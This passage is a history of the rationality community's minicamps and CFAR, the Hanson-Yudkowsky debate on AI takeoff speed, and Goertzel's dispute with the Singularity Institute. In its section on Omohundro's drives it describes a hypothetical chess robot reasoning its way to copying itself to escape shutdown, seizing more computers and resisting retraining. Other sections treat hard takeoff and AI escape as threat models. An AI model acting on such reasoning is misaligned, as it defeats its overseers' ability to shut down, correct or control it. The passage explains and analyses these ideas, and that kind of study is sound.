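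The house that the institute had rented for the boot camp came with a free extra week, so the institute used it to hold a one-week "minicamp" in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June. The teachers were Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani, who co-hosted the Mountain View dinners. According to *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), 112 people applied for just over 20 places. The institute charged nothing for tuition, food or a bed in a shared room, because it hoped that some participants would later do or fund research on existential risk.

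Many participants liked an exercise on the value of information, which taught them to calculate how much it is worth to find something out. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her usual route is five minutes faster than another, and a 30 percent chance that it is five minutes slower. Knowing for certain would give her a 30 percent chance of saving five minutes a trip, an expected saving of 1.5 minutes. Over 400 trips a year that comes to ten hours, so it is worth spending a few mornings timing the routes, though it would not be for a journey she makes only once. The instructors wanted people to notice how long a benefit lasts and how often it recurs, which are easy to overlook.

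At the end participants filled in an anonymous survey, with answers from zero to ten. Salamon (2012), in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, published the main results:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
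| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs)? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |

Participants rated the week itself and the company highest, their new motivation lower and what they had learned lowest. A reader objected that the median answer to almost any question of this kind is about seven. Another said that rationalists, of all people, should have measured reasoning before and after the camp instead of asking participants whether it had improved. Both criticisms are right. The survey also had no comparison group. The institute had about five applicants for every place, so it could have chosen among the suitable ones by lot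 and tested both those admitted and those turned away a year later.

Some participants reported back after about a year. A doctoral student said that he had gone from five hours of research a day to ten, changed his supervisor and won a $24,000 grant, though he had also taught some of the sessions. An employee of the games company Valve said that he dressed better, felt more relaxed among strangers and had deliberately trained himself to want children, because his wife did. A third participant had sold his company and found a new job through someone he met at the camp. He had also kept in touch with almost all the other participants, which makes his favourable report more useful than a single testimonial, but he was happy with the camp himself and the people he asked were his friends.

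A reader asked what evidence there was that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily. A participant listed the ways his life had improved, including that he could now ask women out, but conceded that someone returning from such a retreat would say much the same in different words.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

In July 2011, while the boot camp was still running, the organisers filed the papers for a separate nonprofit to teach rationality. For most of a year they called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". According to Timelines, the name Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) first appeared in the institute's progress report of 8 May 2012, three days before that year's first camp.

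The new camps charged $650 for three days and $1,500 for eight, including food and lodging. The instructors were Salamon, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. They planned five hours of classes a day, with football, poker and karaoke in between. They also planned optional conversations with people from the institute about how to give to charity most effectively.

Some readers thought the advertisement resembled one for a self-help seminar, and one wanted assurance that the camps were not a way of raising funds for the institute. The camps seem to have been losing money, judging by Salamon's figures. Twenty-four people at $650 each would pay $15,600. Food and lodging for four nights, at $115 per person per night, would take about $11,000 of that, leaving about $4,600 for staff. About five staff each needed more than a month to prepare, and most earned $3,000 a month,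 so a weekend camp would lose about $10,000. Salamon replied that the survey and testimonials might have misled people into expecting too much, and that anyone who wanted proof should wait for a later year.

### Friends, employers and landlords

A visitor in mid-2012 found no clear line between these organisations and their employees' private lives. In *Berkeley visit report*, Evelyn, who ran a Less Wrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, describes four days as the guest of Shannon Friedman. Friedman, the other host of the Mountain View dinners, had offered her spare room to women from the site and was by now helping Galef with CFAR's marketing. De Blanc, a researcher from the fellows' house, moved out of his studio so that Evelyn could sleep there. Muehlhauser made time to discuss the finance work of Evelyn's travelling companion. The organiser of the Berkeley meetup shared his groceries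 with the two guests and explained on a bus how to change one's habits with rewards.

On Saturday they all went to a housewarming at a San Francisco house nicknamed Asgard. Yudkowsky and Smith were there, and Smith showed Evelyn the difference between compulsion and direction by pushing her gently on the breastbone, twice. She counted about as many women as men, a very different mix from the one in the site's surveys. By the end of the trip she had met most of CFAR's teachers and the head of the institute without visiting an office.

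People could go from reader to colleague quickly partly because a newcomer who had read the Sequences already shared a vocabulary with the rest of the group. The boot camp had required applicants to have read at least some of the posts. Free or cheap lodging let people stay long enough to be useful. After a month of shared meals, the staff also knew far more about a fellow's reliability than they could learn from a résumé, and with so few paid jobs to fill, they could choose from people they already trusted.

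The same arrangement gave fellows good reasons to keep their doubts to themselves. A fellow depended on the institute for a bed, meals, work and most of the people he talked to, and he could lose all four after a serious quarrel. He also lived among people who believed that human survival might depend on their work, which made it hard to justify a day off or a return to graduate school.

Few of the participants described such pressure at the time. Blume said that living in the house had made him stronger by pushing him to take on responsibilities. One person at the 2011 minicamp looked for signs of a group cheering for its own side and found none, and he reported that many of the others strongly doubted the arguments about existential risk. But nearly all these accounts come from people who stayed on good terms with the community and were writing for its other members. A minicamp also lasted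 only a week, after which the sceptics returned to their own jobs and homes.

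## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate on how fast AI would improve itself

The institute's fellows felt such urgency because they thought a machine might go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone could correct it. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He and Yudkowsky had argued about it on Overcoming Bias, first in June 2008 and then at length from 12 November into December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The collected exchange, with later additions, fills more than 700 pages.

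On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

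### The UberTool company

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has chosen a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

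The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse to a thousand computer professionals, none of whom had seen a mouse before. Engelbart had the right idea years before almost anyone else, and a skilled team to pursue it. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without ever coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate slowly among many builders and users.

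Gains of this kind also spread to competitors. Hanson listed conditions that let the winner of a technological race pull far ahead, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Shared standards, information leaks and the need to buy from one another keep competitors closer to the same level. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

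Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. He did not see why an AI would build up a greater advantage than a team of people with good tools.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought of both evolution and human invention as *optimization*, a search that finds rare, useful designs among a vast number of useless ones. Someone who jumbles the parts of a car at random will almost never get a vehicle, but an engineer gets one reliably. His argument had four steps:

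1. For billions of years natural selection improved organisms but hardly ever improved its own way of searching. The few exceptions, such as sex, made everything afterwards go faster.
2. Human brains search far more efficiently, and people pass on what they find through language and writing. But the brain that does the searching has stayed much the same since the invention of farming.
3. An AI that understood its own source code could improve the part of itself that makes improvements. Each gain would then help it find the next.
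4. Below some threshold of ability nothing would happen, just as a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain would get nowhere. Above the threshold, progress would take off.

If the fourth step is right, a single project could overtake all the others, because the AI's own work would contribute more to its progress than anything it could buy or copy from outside. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine that thought millions of times faster than people would have to keep to the economy's pace or cooperate with it.

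Yudkowsky used the example of a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. This illustrates feedback well, but economies already grow exponentially, and a hard takeoff requires either faster-than-exponential growth or an extraordinarily short doubling time. Hanson found the short doubling time the hardest part to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would outpace every competing team, since teams need far longer than that to react, but no past growth had come close to that rate.

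### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own forecast was bold. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he described two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted two kinds of curve to 54 data points. In the first, which he preferred, one mode of growth can replace another either abruptly or gradually. The second adds the modes together and needs an extra one to match the slow start of industry. These figures come from his May 2000 revision.

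| Mode | Doubling time, preferred curve | Became dominant | Doubling time, simple sum | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

If the next jump in growth resembled the earlier ones, the preferred curve implied an economy that doubled every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. The simple sum gave doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Both curves fitted the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, so the data were little help in choosing between these forecasts.

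Hanson's estimate also changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he told the Extropians to expect a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson, 1998). The December 2000 abstract of the later version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* described the new doubling time as "measured in days, not years" (Hanson, 2000).

Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and using them to predict economic growth over the following century. The economy actually grew by a factor of 37. The simple sum gave 35, but his preferred curve gave only 22, mostly because it put the transition to industry too late. Its doubling time for industry was almost the same as the one from the full data, so he concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates.

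The ancient figures are weak. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits Hanson with being the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a span, but he relied mainly on figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. The series is also little evidence of a pattern, because it contains only three jumps and the first is doubtful, since Hanson had to compare the growth of an economy with the growth of animal brains.

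By 2008 Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Yudkowsky also expected enormous changes within a few years of their start, but he thought one machine might outpace the rest of the economy, while Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up.

Yudkowsky objected that a trend is a poor guide once its cause has changed. He had made the same objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part, and a manager can estimate how long a project will take from similar projects. But for something truly new, he thought people could only reason about causes and reach rough conclusions. He thought much faster minds ought to speed up progress, but he would not say by how much.

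Hanson answered that economists had spent decades studying systems that grow by accumulating knowledge, and that an AI improving itself was one such system. He still saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth modes would not continue.

### A toy model

A simple equation, which neither man used in this form, makes the disagreement more exact:

dI/dt = I^k

Here I is the intelligence of a system, t is time, and the left side is the speed at which I grows. The exponent k measures the return on reinvested intelligence. If I doubles, progress becomes 2^k times as fast. (This k is an exponent, unlike the multiplier in the chain-reaction comparison.) Starting from I = 1, the system develops as follows:

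| k | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Already infinite at t = 1 |

With k = 0.5, a smarter system works faster, but the remaining improvements get harder even more quickly, so its percentage growth falls. With k = 1, the two effects balance and growth is exponential, as with the wheelbarrow. With k = 2, the system's speed increases more quickly than the difficulty of the improvements, so its percentage growth rises and the equation gives infinite intelligence at t = 1. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must fail before then, when the machine reaches some limit the equation leaves out.

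Such curves have a bad record as forecasts. Hanson found that the curve that best fit world output reached infinity in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and dated doomsday to Friday, 13 November 2026.

The value of k also affects whether one project can increase its lead. Suppose a rival starts 10 percent behind the leader and neither learns anything from the other. With k = 0.5, the rival catches up gradually and is only about 5 percent behind by t = 2. With k = 1, it stays 10 percent behind. With k = 2, the rival is at about 8 when the leader reaches 100. Leaks would narrow all these gaps. Hanson doubted that a single project would take over, both because he thought returns to one project working alone were low and because he thought its discoveries would spread.

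For most of the time in which they could still act, people watching such a system would have trouble telling whether k was 0.9, 1 or 1.1. At t = 1, the system would be at 2.59, 2.72 or 2.87, respectively. By t = 9, it would be at about 600, 8,000 or ten billion.

The equation also leaves out chips, experiments and data, and it sets the basic speed of research to 1. If research were a thousand times faster, even k = 1 could look like a hard takeoff to everyone outside the laboratory.

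### Evolution, farming and a database of common sense

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k was high came from human evolution. To the suggestion that each further step in intelligence might take exponentially more work, he replied that natural selection had acted on human ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and the steps had not taken exponentially longer. This is decent evidence that small changes could keep improving a brain of that kind. It is weaker evidence about a machine near the limits of its own understanding, because natural selection improved brains without any understanding of how they worked.

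He also pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have similar brains, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A fairly small change in design evidently had huge effects. But much of what people can do comes from knowledge that many others collected over thousands of years, so the comparison also partly supports Hanson.

Hanson tried to test the theory against history. He argued that if changes in the method of searching matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with inventions such as sex, writing and science. Perhaps two of the five main early events he took from the fossil record fitted this pattern. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live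 in one place.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. In his example, a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better. If the supply of prey is fixed, the number of wolves may fall even though evolution has produced a better hunter. Yudkowsky was right that a head count is a poor measure of design, but he offered no other measure that could have proved him wrong. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had *some* data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky said he needed only enough precision to ask whether history allowed a smooth, slow takeoff.

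Hanson's evidence had a different weakness. Human brains did the work in all of his economic modes, so the rise of farming and industry provides little evidence about what happens when something other than a human brain takes over the research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AI lacked. In the 1980s the programmer Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself, but its progress stalled. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know too little, and started Cyc, a huge database in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible, and reasoned that if knowledge mattered more than design, a clever new design would be less likely to let an AI improve itself rapidly.

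Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed a test: replace every English word inside a program with a random label and see what the program could still do. He expected that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as before, while Cyc would be left with little more than some simple logic and perhaps the number four. Hanson objected that a person would also fail this test if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke.

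In February 2010 Hanson returned to the subject with a parody. Land around New York had been worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of the people a buyer could meet there. In the parody, a genius who discovers a deep mathematical theory of cities could therefore design a better one, earn trillions, use the money to improve the theory, and eventually conquer the world. Hanson wrote that nobody fears this "city-ularity", because cities work well when people get many details right.

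The parody is effective against the idea that one brilliant insight would set off an explosion, but less effective against the idea of an AI that can do large amounts of ordinary research. A planner may wait decades to see whether a new district succeeds, while a program can test many small changes to software in a day. If progress consists of thousands of details, a machine that can work on thousands at once might have an advantage.

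### The live debate and the 2013 paper

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first reached an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so it is hard to tell how many changed their minds.

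After the 2008 debate, Hanson put the main question more clearly than he or Yudkowsky had at the time. He asked how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. If there are a few large ones, a team that finds the first may build an AI that finds the rest before anyone else, but no team will find enough of them alone if there are thousands of small ones.

An economist writing for Econlib didn't think the question deserved so much effort. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would come gradually and in many places, if it came at all, but was surprised that Hanson took the possibility seriously. He thought people learned more about the world by observation than by imagination, which is usually good advice but offers little help with a machine that nobody has built yet.

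In 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he moved closer to Hanson's way of arguing. He identified the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. The toy model calls this k. He examined the evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down its curves of returns and say which ones the historical evidence had ruled out.

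Chess shows why this is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Ten doublings multiply the computing power by 1,024 and add 600 points. Measured by rating, the returns diminish steeply, since the rating rises linearly while computing power grows exponentially. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same 600 points improve the odds about 32-fold, which is a much better return. Nobody knows which scale is the better model for intelligence.

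DeepMind's AlphaZero provided a more dramatic example in 2017, when it went from random moves to superhuman chess within 24 hours, knowing only the rules. A simple, general method had overtaken centuries of human chess knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But AlphaZero did not improve its own method of learning, which DeepMind's engineers had written, and getting better at chess did not help it design a better AlphaZero. It is therefore good evidence that a program can learn quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about k.

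### Measuring the feedback

Researchers can now try to measure the feedback directly, because AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their simplest model, it is that k must exceed 1. They estimated the strength of the feedback with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI into one score:

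1. A model that scores one point higher makes researchers more productive by some percentage.
2. Over time, more research effort raises the efficiency of AI software by about the same percentage. Both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Software that is about 15 percent more efficient yields a model that scores one point higher.

Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent for each of the 16 points gained since February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. So each point would produce a little under 0.6 of another. By the chain-reaction arithmetic, one extra point would lead to about 1.3 more before the effect died out.

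This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, the feedback would be only about 4 percent a point. But they also cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI software grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would already exceed. They also expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

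Two of the paper's nine economists work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss several reasons it might fizzle out, including shortages of computing power, data and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. An AI might also speed up only part of the work. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, for example, an AI can at most double its speed, however intelligent it is.

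Other figures show how much the companies now rely on AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from the company, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discusses, shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure input, and a company can spend far more on AI without making discoveries much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

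That is evidence against a hard takeoff under way today, but weaker evidence against one next year. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without such feedback. In the paper's model, a field of research groups that share their improvements can become self-amplifying even if no single group does. That would be the kind of intelligence explosion Hanson found more plausible. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate loop.

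### How the predictions have fared

In 2008, while discussing Kurzweil's record, Hanson wrote that scoring a forecast properly requires a probability and a rival forecast of the same event. Few of the claims in the debate meet this standard. His own 1 percent estimate does, but no AI can yet do its makers' research without them, so the absence of a hard takeoff so far is only slight evidence in his favour.

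So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. No project has secretly passed all the others. Several companies have built systems of similar ability by combining many improvements with enormous amounts of computing power, and they have learned from one another's methods. AI research has changed in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote everything themselves, then took short pieces of code from chatbots, and later gave agents whole files to write. AI became famous and profitable while people still did much of the work of improving it, whereas Yudkowsky, in Hanson's summary, had expected an AI that could remain almost invisible to the world until it took off.

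Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the technology. No leading system grew out of Cyc, and systems that learn for themselves have far surpassed it. Hanson guessed that detailed copies of human brains would arrive first, in roughly two to six decades. That period does not begin until about 2028, but artificial systems are already so far ahead that he will probably be wrong. He was partly right about knowledge, since today's systems need vast amounts of text, although they absorb it without anyone entering facts by hand.

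Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw this combination of simple learning methods and huge quantities of data. Yudkowsky had expected success to come from deep mathematical insight, and has since written that AI advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued it would when debating Hanson. He still expects a foom. He is most confident that it would happen once an AI was well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and is less sure the further below that level the AI is.

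## Ben Goertzel's dispute with the Singularity Institute

Ben Goertzel, unlike Hanson, was trying to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and at first the Singularity Institute helped him. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's software. By late 2010, people who shared the institute's views were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought its success would kill everybody.

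Goertzel and Yudkowsky had disagreed for a decade by then. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York and urged the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed off Flare, his own programming language for building an AGI. Goertzel sees this as a contradiction that Yudkowsky never resolved. The criticism is fair for 2000, but from late 2002 Yudkowsky applied the same caution to his own project.

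Goertzel was the institute's director of research, but the only work he directed there was OpenCog, and his connection to the institute weakened after Vassar took over from Emerson. He gave up the title, stayed on as an adviser and kept speaking at the summits. In 2006 he had given a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told the audience at the 2009 summit that he had seven of the ten years left, though the forecast had assumed that people would really try. He spoke that day about virtual pets, robot children and artificial scientists as routes to a beneficial AGI.

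### What Goertzel called the Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI work that drew many hostile comments. One person told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. On 29 October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) described the belief behind such remarks, which was that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

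He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the step from "might" to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for that step, so he put one together from things he had often heard people around the institute say:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
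2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly lose all respect for the real ones.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design is highly likely to end with an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

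Goertzel admitted that the argument makes sense to anyone who accepts its premises. But the last two premises are probabilities, so the overall danger is their product. If a hard takeoff has a 50 percent chance of happening, and a takeoff has a 50 percent chance of ending badly, the danger is 25 percent. To reach 90 percent, each chance would have to be about 95 percent. Few people would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, though, so even a risk well below the one the Scary Idea claims could justify much of the institute's alarm.

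Less Wrong readers discussed the essay at length in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One was puzzled by Goertzel's complaint, since his summary matched what they had read on the site. But when someone asked for a single link to the full argument, others could offer only a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, a collection of links and a two-page conference summary by Sotala. Another reader asked where the institute's probability estimates were, and thought the evidence too thin to justify giving people nightmares or asking them for most of their money. AI developers still complain about the lack of a single full argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to".

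Goertzel also named Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom as people who knew the institute's position well and rejected it. A reader asked for evidence about Bostrom, and other readers found only a paper in which he urged caution, as Goertzel himself did. By 2025 Goertzel was calling Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* an "anti-AGI work".

### Intelligence and goals

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, but he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would stop a mind from crushing others. He was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

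People at the institute thought that intelligence and goals were independent. Bostrom later named this the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As in Legg's measure, intelligence here means skill at reaching goals of any kind. A program that finds the fastest road to a hospital can also find the fastest road away from a robbed bank, and making it better at finding roads would not give it a preference about who uses it. A planner has a reason to change its final goal only if the change would serve a goal it already has. In 1997 Yudkowsky had assumed that intelligence and goals were not independent.

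The thesis is about which combinations are possible and leaves open which are common. One commenter on Less Wrong argued that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it would miss endless opportunities to cooperate profitably with people. Another commenter asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium.

A third appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with people who are worse. Others answered that the principle applies only to a choice between trading with people and ignoring them, whereas a powerful AI could also replace them. Suppose a person produces one unit of something a day, while a machine made from the same atoms would produce a thousand. An AI that cares only about output does best by replacing the person with the machine. This answer works well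 for an AI that can build whatever it needs, but less well for an early AI that still depends on people to run the power stations.

### Omohundro's drives

In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro explained why an indifferent AI probably wouldn't leave people alone. He presented the paper in 2008 at a conference in the series that Goertzel organised. It developed his talk at the 2007 summit. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear in an AI unless its designers counteract it, and his first example was a robot built only to play chess.

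Suppose the robot gets a point for each chess game it wins, wins eight games a day and learns that its owner will switch it off tomorrow night. If it does nothing, it will win eight more games. If it instead spends tomorrow copying itself to another computer, where it has a 10 percent chance of running for a year, it gives up those eight games for an expected 292. So it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody told it to fear that. It also has a reason to take over more computers, since it could play more games on them, and to stop its owner from teaching it to want only to win at draughts, since it would then win no more chess games.

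The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a system can pursue further with more time and material. But it assumes that the system considers long-term consequences and that its goal has no natural end. A robot whose only goal is to win one game this afternoon gains almost nothing by escaping. (Whether an AGI needs its own goals became a separate dispute in 2012.) Designers can use Omohundro's argument to predict which failures to expect from a carelessly built agent, but not how often designers will be careless.

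### How fragile are human values?

Goertzel doubted the second premise. He argued that people's values must be fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will go on changing along with technology. A reader replied in *Ben Goertzel* that he had misstated the problem. The reader's main worry was that programmers would never get human values right in the first place, because they underestimate how complicated these values are and settle for crude substitutes. The possibility that nearly human values would drift was a lesser concern.

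Yudkowsky had made the case in "Value is Fragile" (2009), using boredom as his example. A machine with every human value except the desire for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A toy calculation shows why such an omission matters more as the machine becomes more powerful. Suppose a good life needs both pleasure and variety, its value is the product of the two, and there are ten units to divide between them.

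| | Pleasure | Variety | Value of the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even division | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Weak machine that counts only pleasure | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Powerful machine that counts only pleasure | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weak machine does so little harm that its makers might think they had almost succeeded. The powerful machine has the same goal but leaves nothing worth having. If the value of a life were the sum of the two numbers, all three rows would total ten and the omission would do no harm. The argument therefore depends on whether the missing value is essential or just one good thing among many.

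Goertzel's examples from history don't settle this. Values changed from one century to the next, but people still got bored and loved their children, and none of them had the power to pursue a single value to its limit.

Elsewhere in the essay he agreed that human value was complex, and added that it was "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". He used this to argue against the institute that nobody can prove a design is friendly without being able to say precisely what "friendly" means.

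### Proof or practice

Goertzel had other doubts about proving AGI safe. A proof that a physical machine is safe assumes that current physics is correct, and physicists may later revise it. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. In May 2024 he published a post calling provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept".

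In 2010 Goertzel proposed that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and develop a theory by studying the systems' ethics and thinking. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the world and stop dangerous technologies. He expected an AGI to learn human values best by living and working with people. He also thought researchers would have time for this work, because he expected progress to be gradual up to the level of a very intelligent person and considered a hard takeoff before then very unlikely.

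Programmers on Less Wrong argued about whether anyone could test an AGI. One wrote that new software nearly always has bugs, so an untested AGI will probably have some in the parts that are supposed to stop it from killing people, and that it wouldn't try to fix an error in its own goals. Another replied that programmers test software because it has bugs, and that people who wanted a proof before the first run must know little about testing. The answer to this was that the first full test might itself cause the disaster.

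Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on whether there is a stage when an AI is capable enough for researchers to learn from but too weak to escape. One reader suggested that at such a stage, researchers could keep their AIs from running their own improvements, ask them to design a provably friendly successor, and have people check the proof. Another argued that if several AIs are improving themselves at once, the one that spends the least time checking its successors will win. This problem affects Goertzel's plan as much as the institute's, since a team that stops to study its artificial toddlers also falls behind.

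Goertzel worried more about malicious people than about hard takeoffs. Such people might take early AGIs and use them for destruction, or hurriedly build a superhuman one that then did terrible things of its own accord. When a reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea, another explained that it called for different precautions. If the danger comes from the people who use a technology, governments can try to control who gets it, as they do with nuclear weapons. But if the danger comes from the technology itself, as it would if the first nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, nobody should use it.

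### Nobody picks a mind at random

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel accepted the first premise with mild doubts. By 2025 he had a much better objection, that choosing a mind at random from all possible minds would be bizarre and difficult, and that nobody plans to do it. He argued that builders will instead start from some version of human values and aim to serve at least some people.

This is correct as a point about probability. Programs that play good chess are also extremely rare among all possible programs, yet programmers write them regularly. The rarity of friendly minds therefore doesn't show how likely the next AGI is to be unfriendly. Estimating that would require knowing what builders aim for and how often their methods fail to achieve it.

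If friendly minds are rare, though, nobody should expect to build one by accident. Programmers get good chess programs because they try to, and because they can see from every lost game that something is wrong. Builders of friendly minds would also have to aim for friendliness, and they would need some way of noticing when they have missed. That is harder than with chess, because a system with bad goals may behave well while it is weak. Kurzweil had made much the same point at the 2009 summit, in answer to Chalmers.

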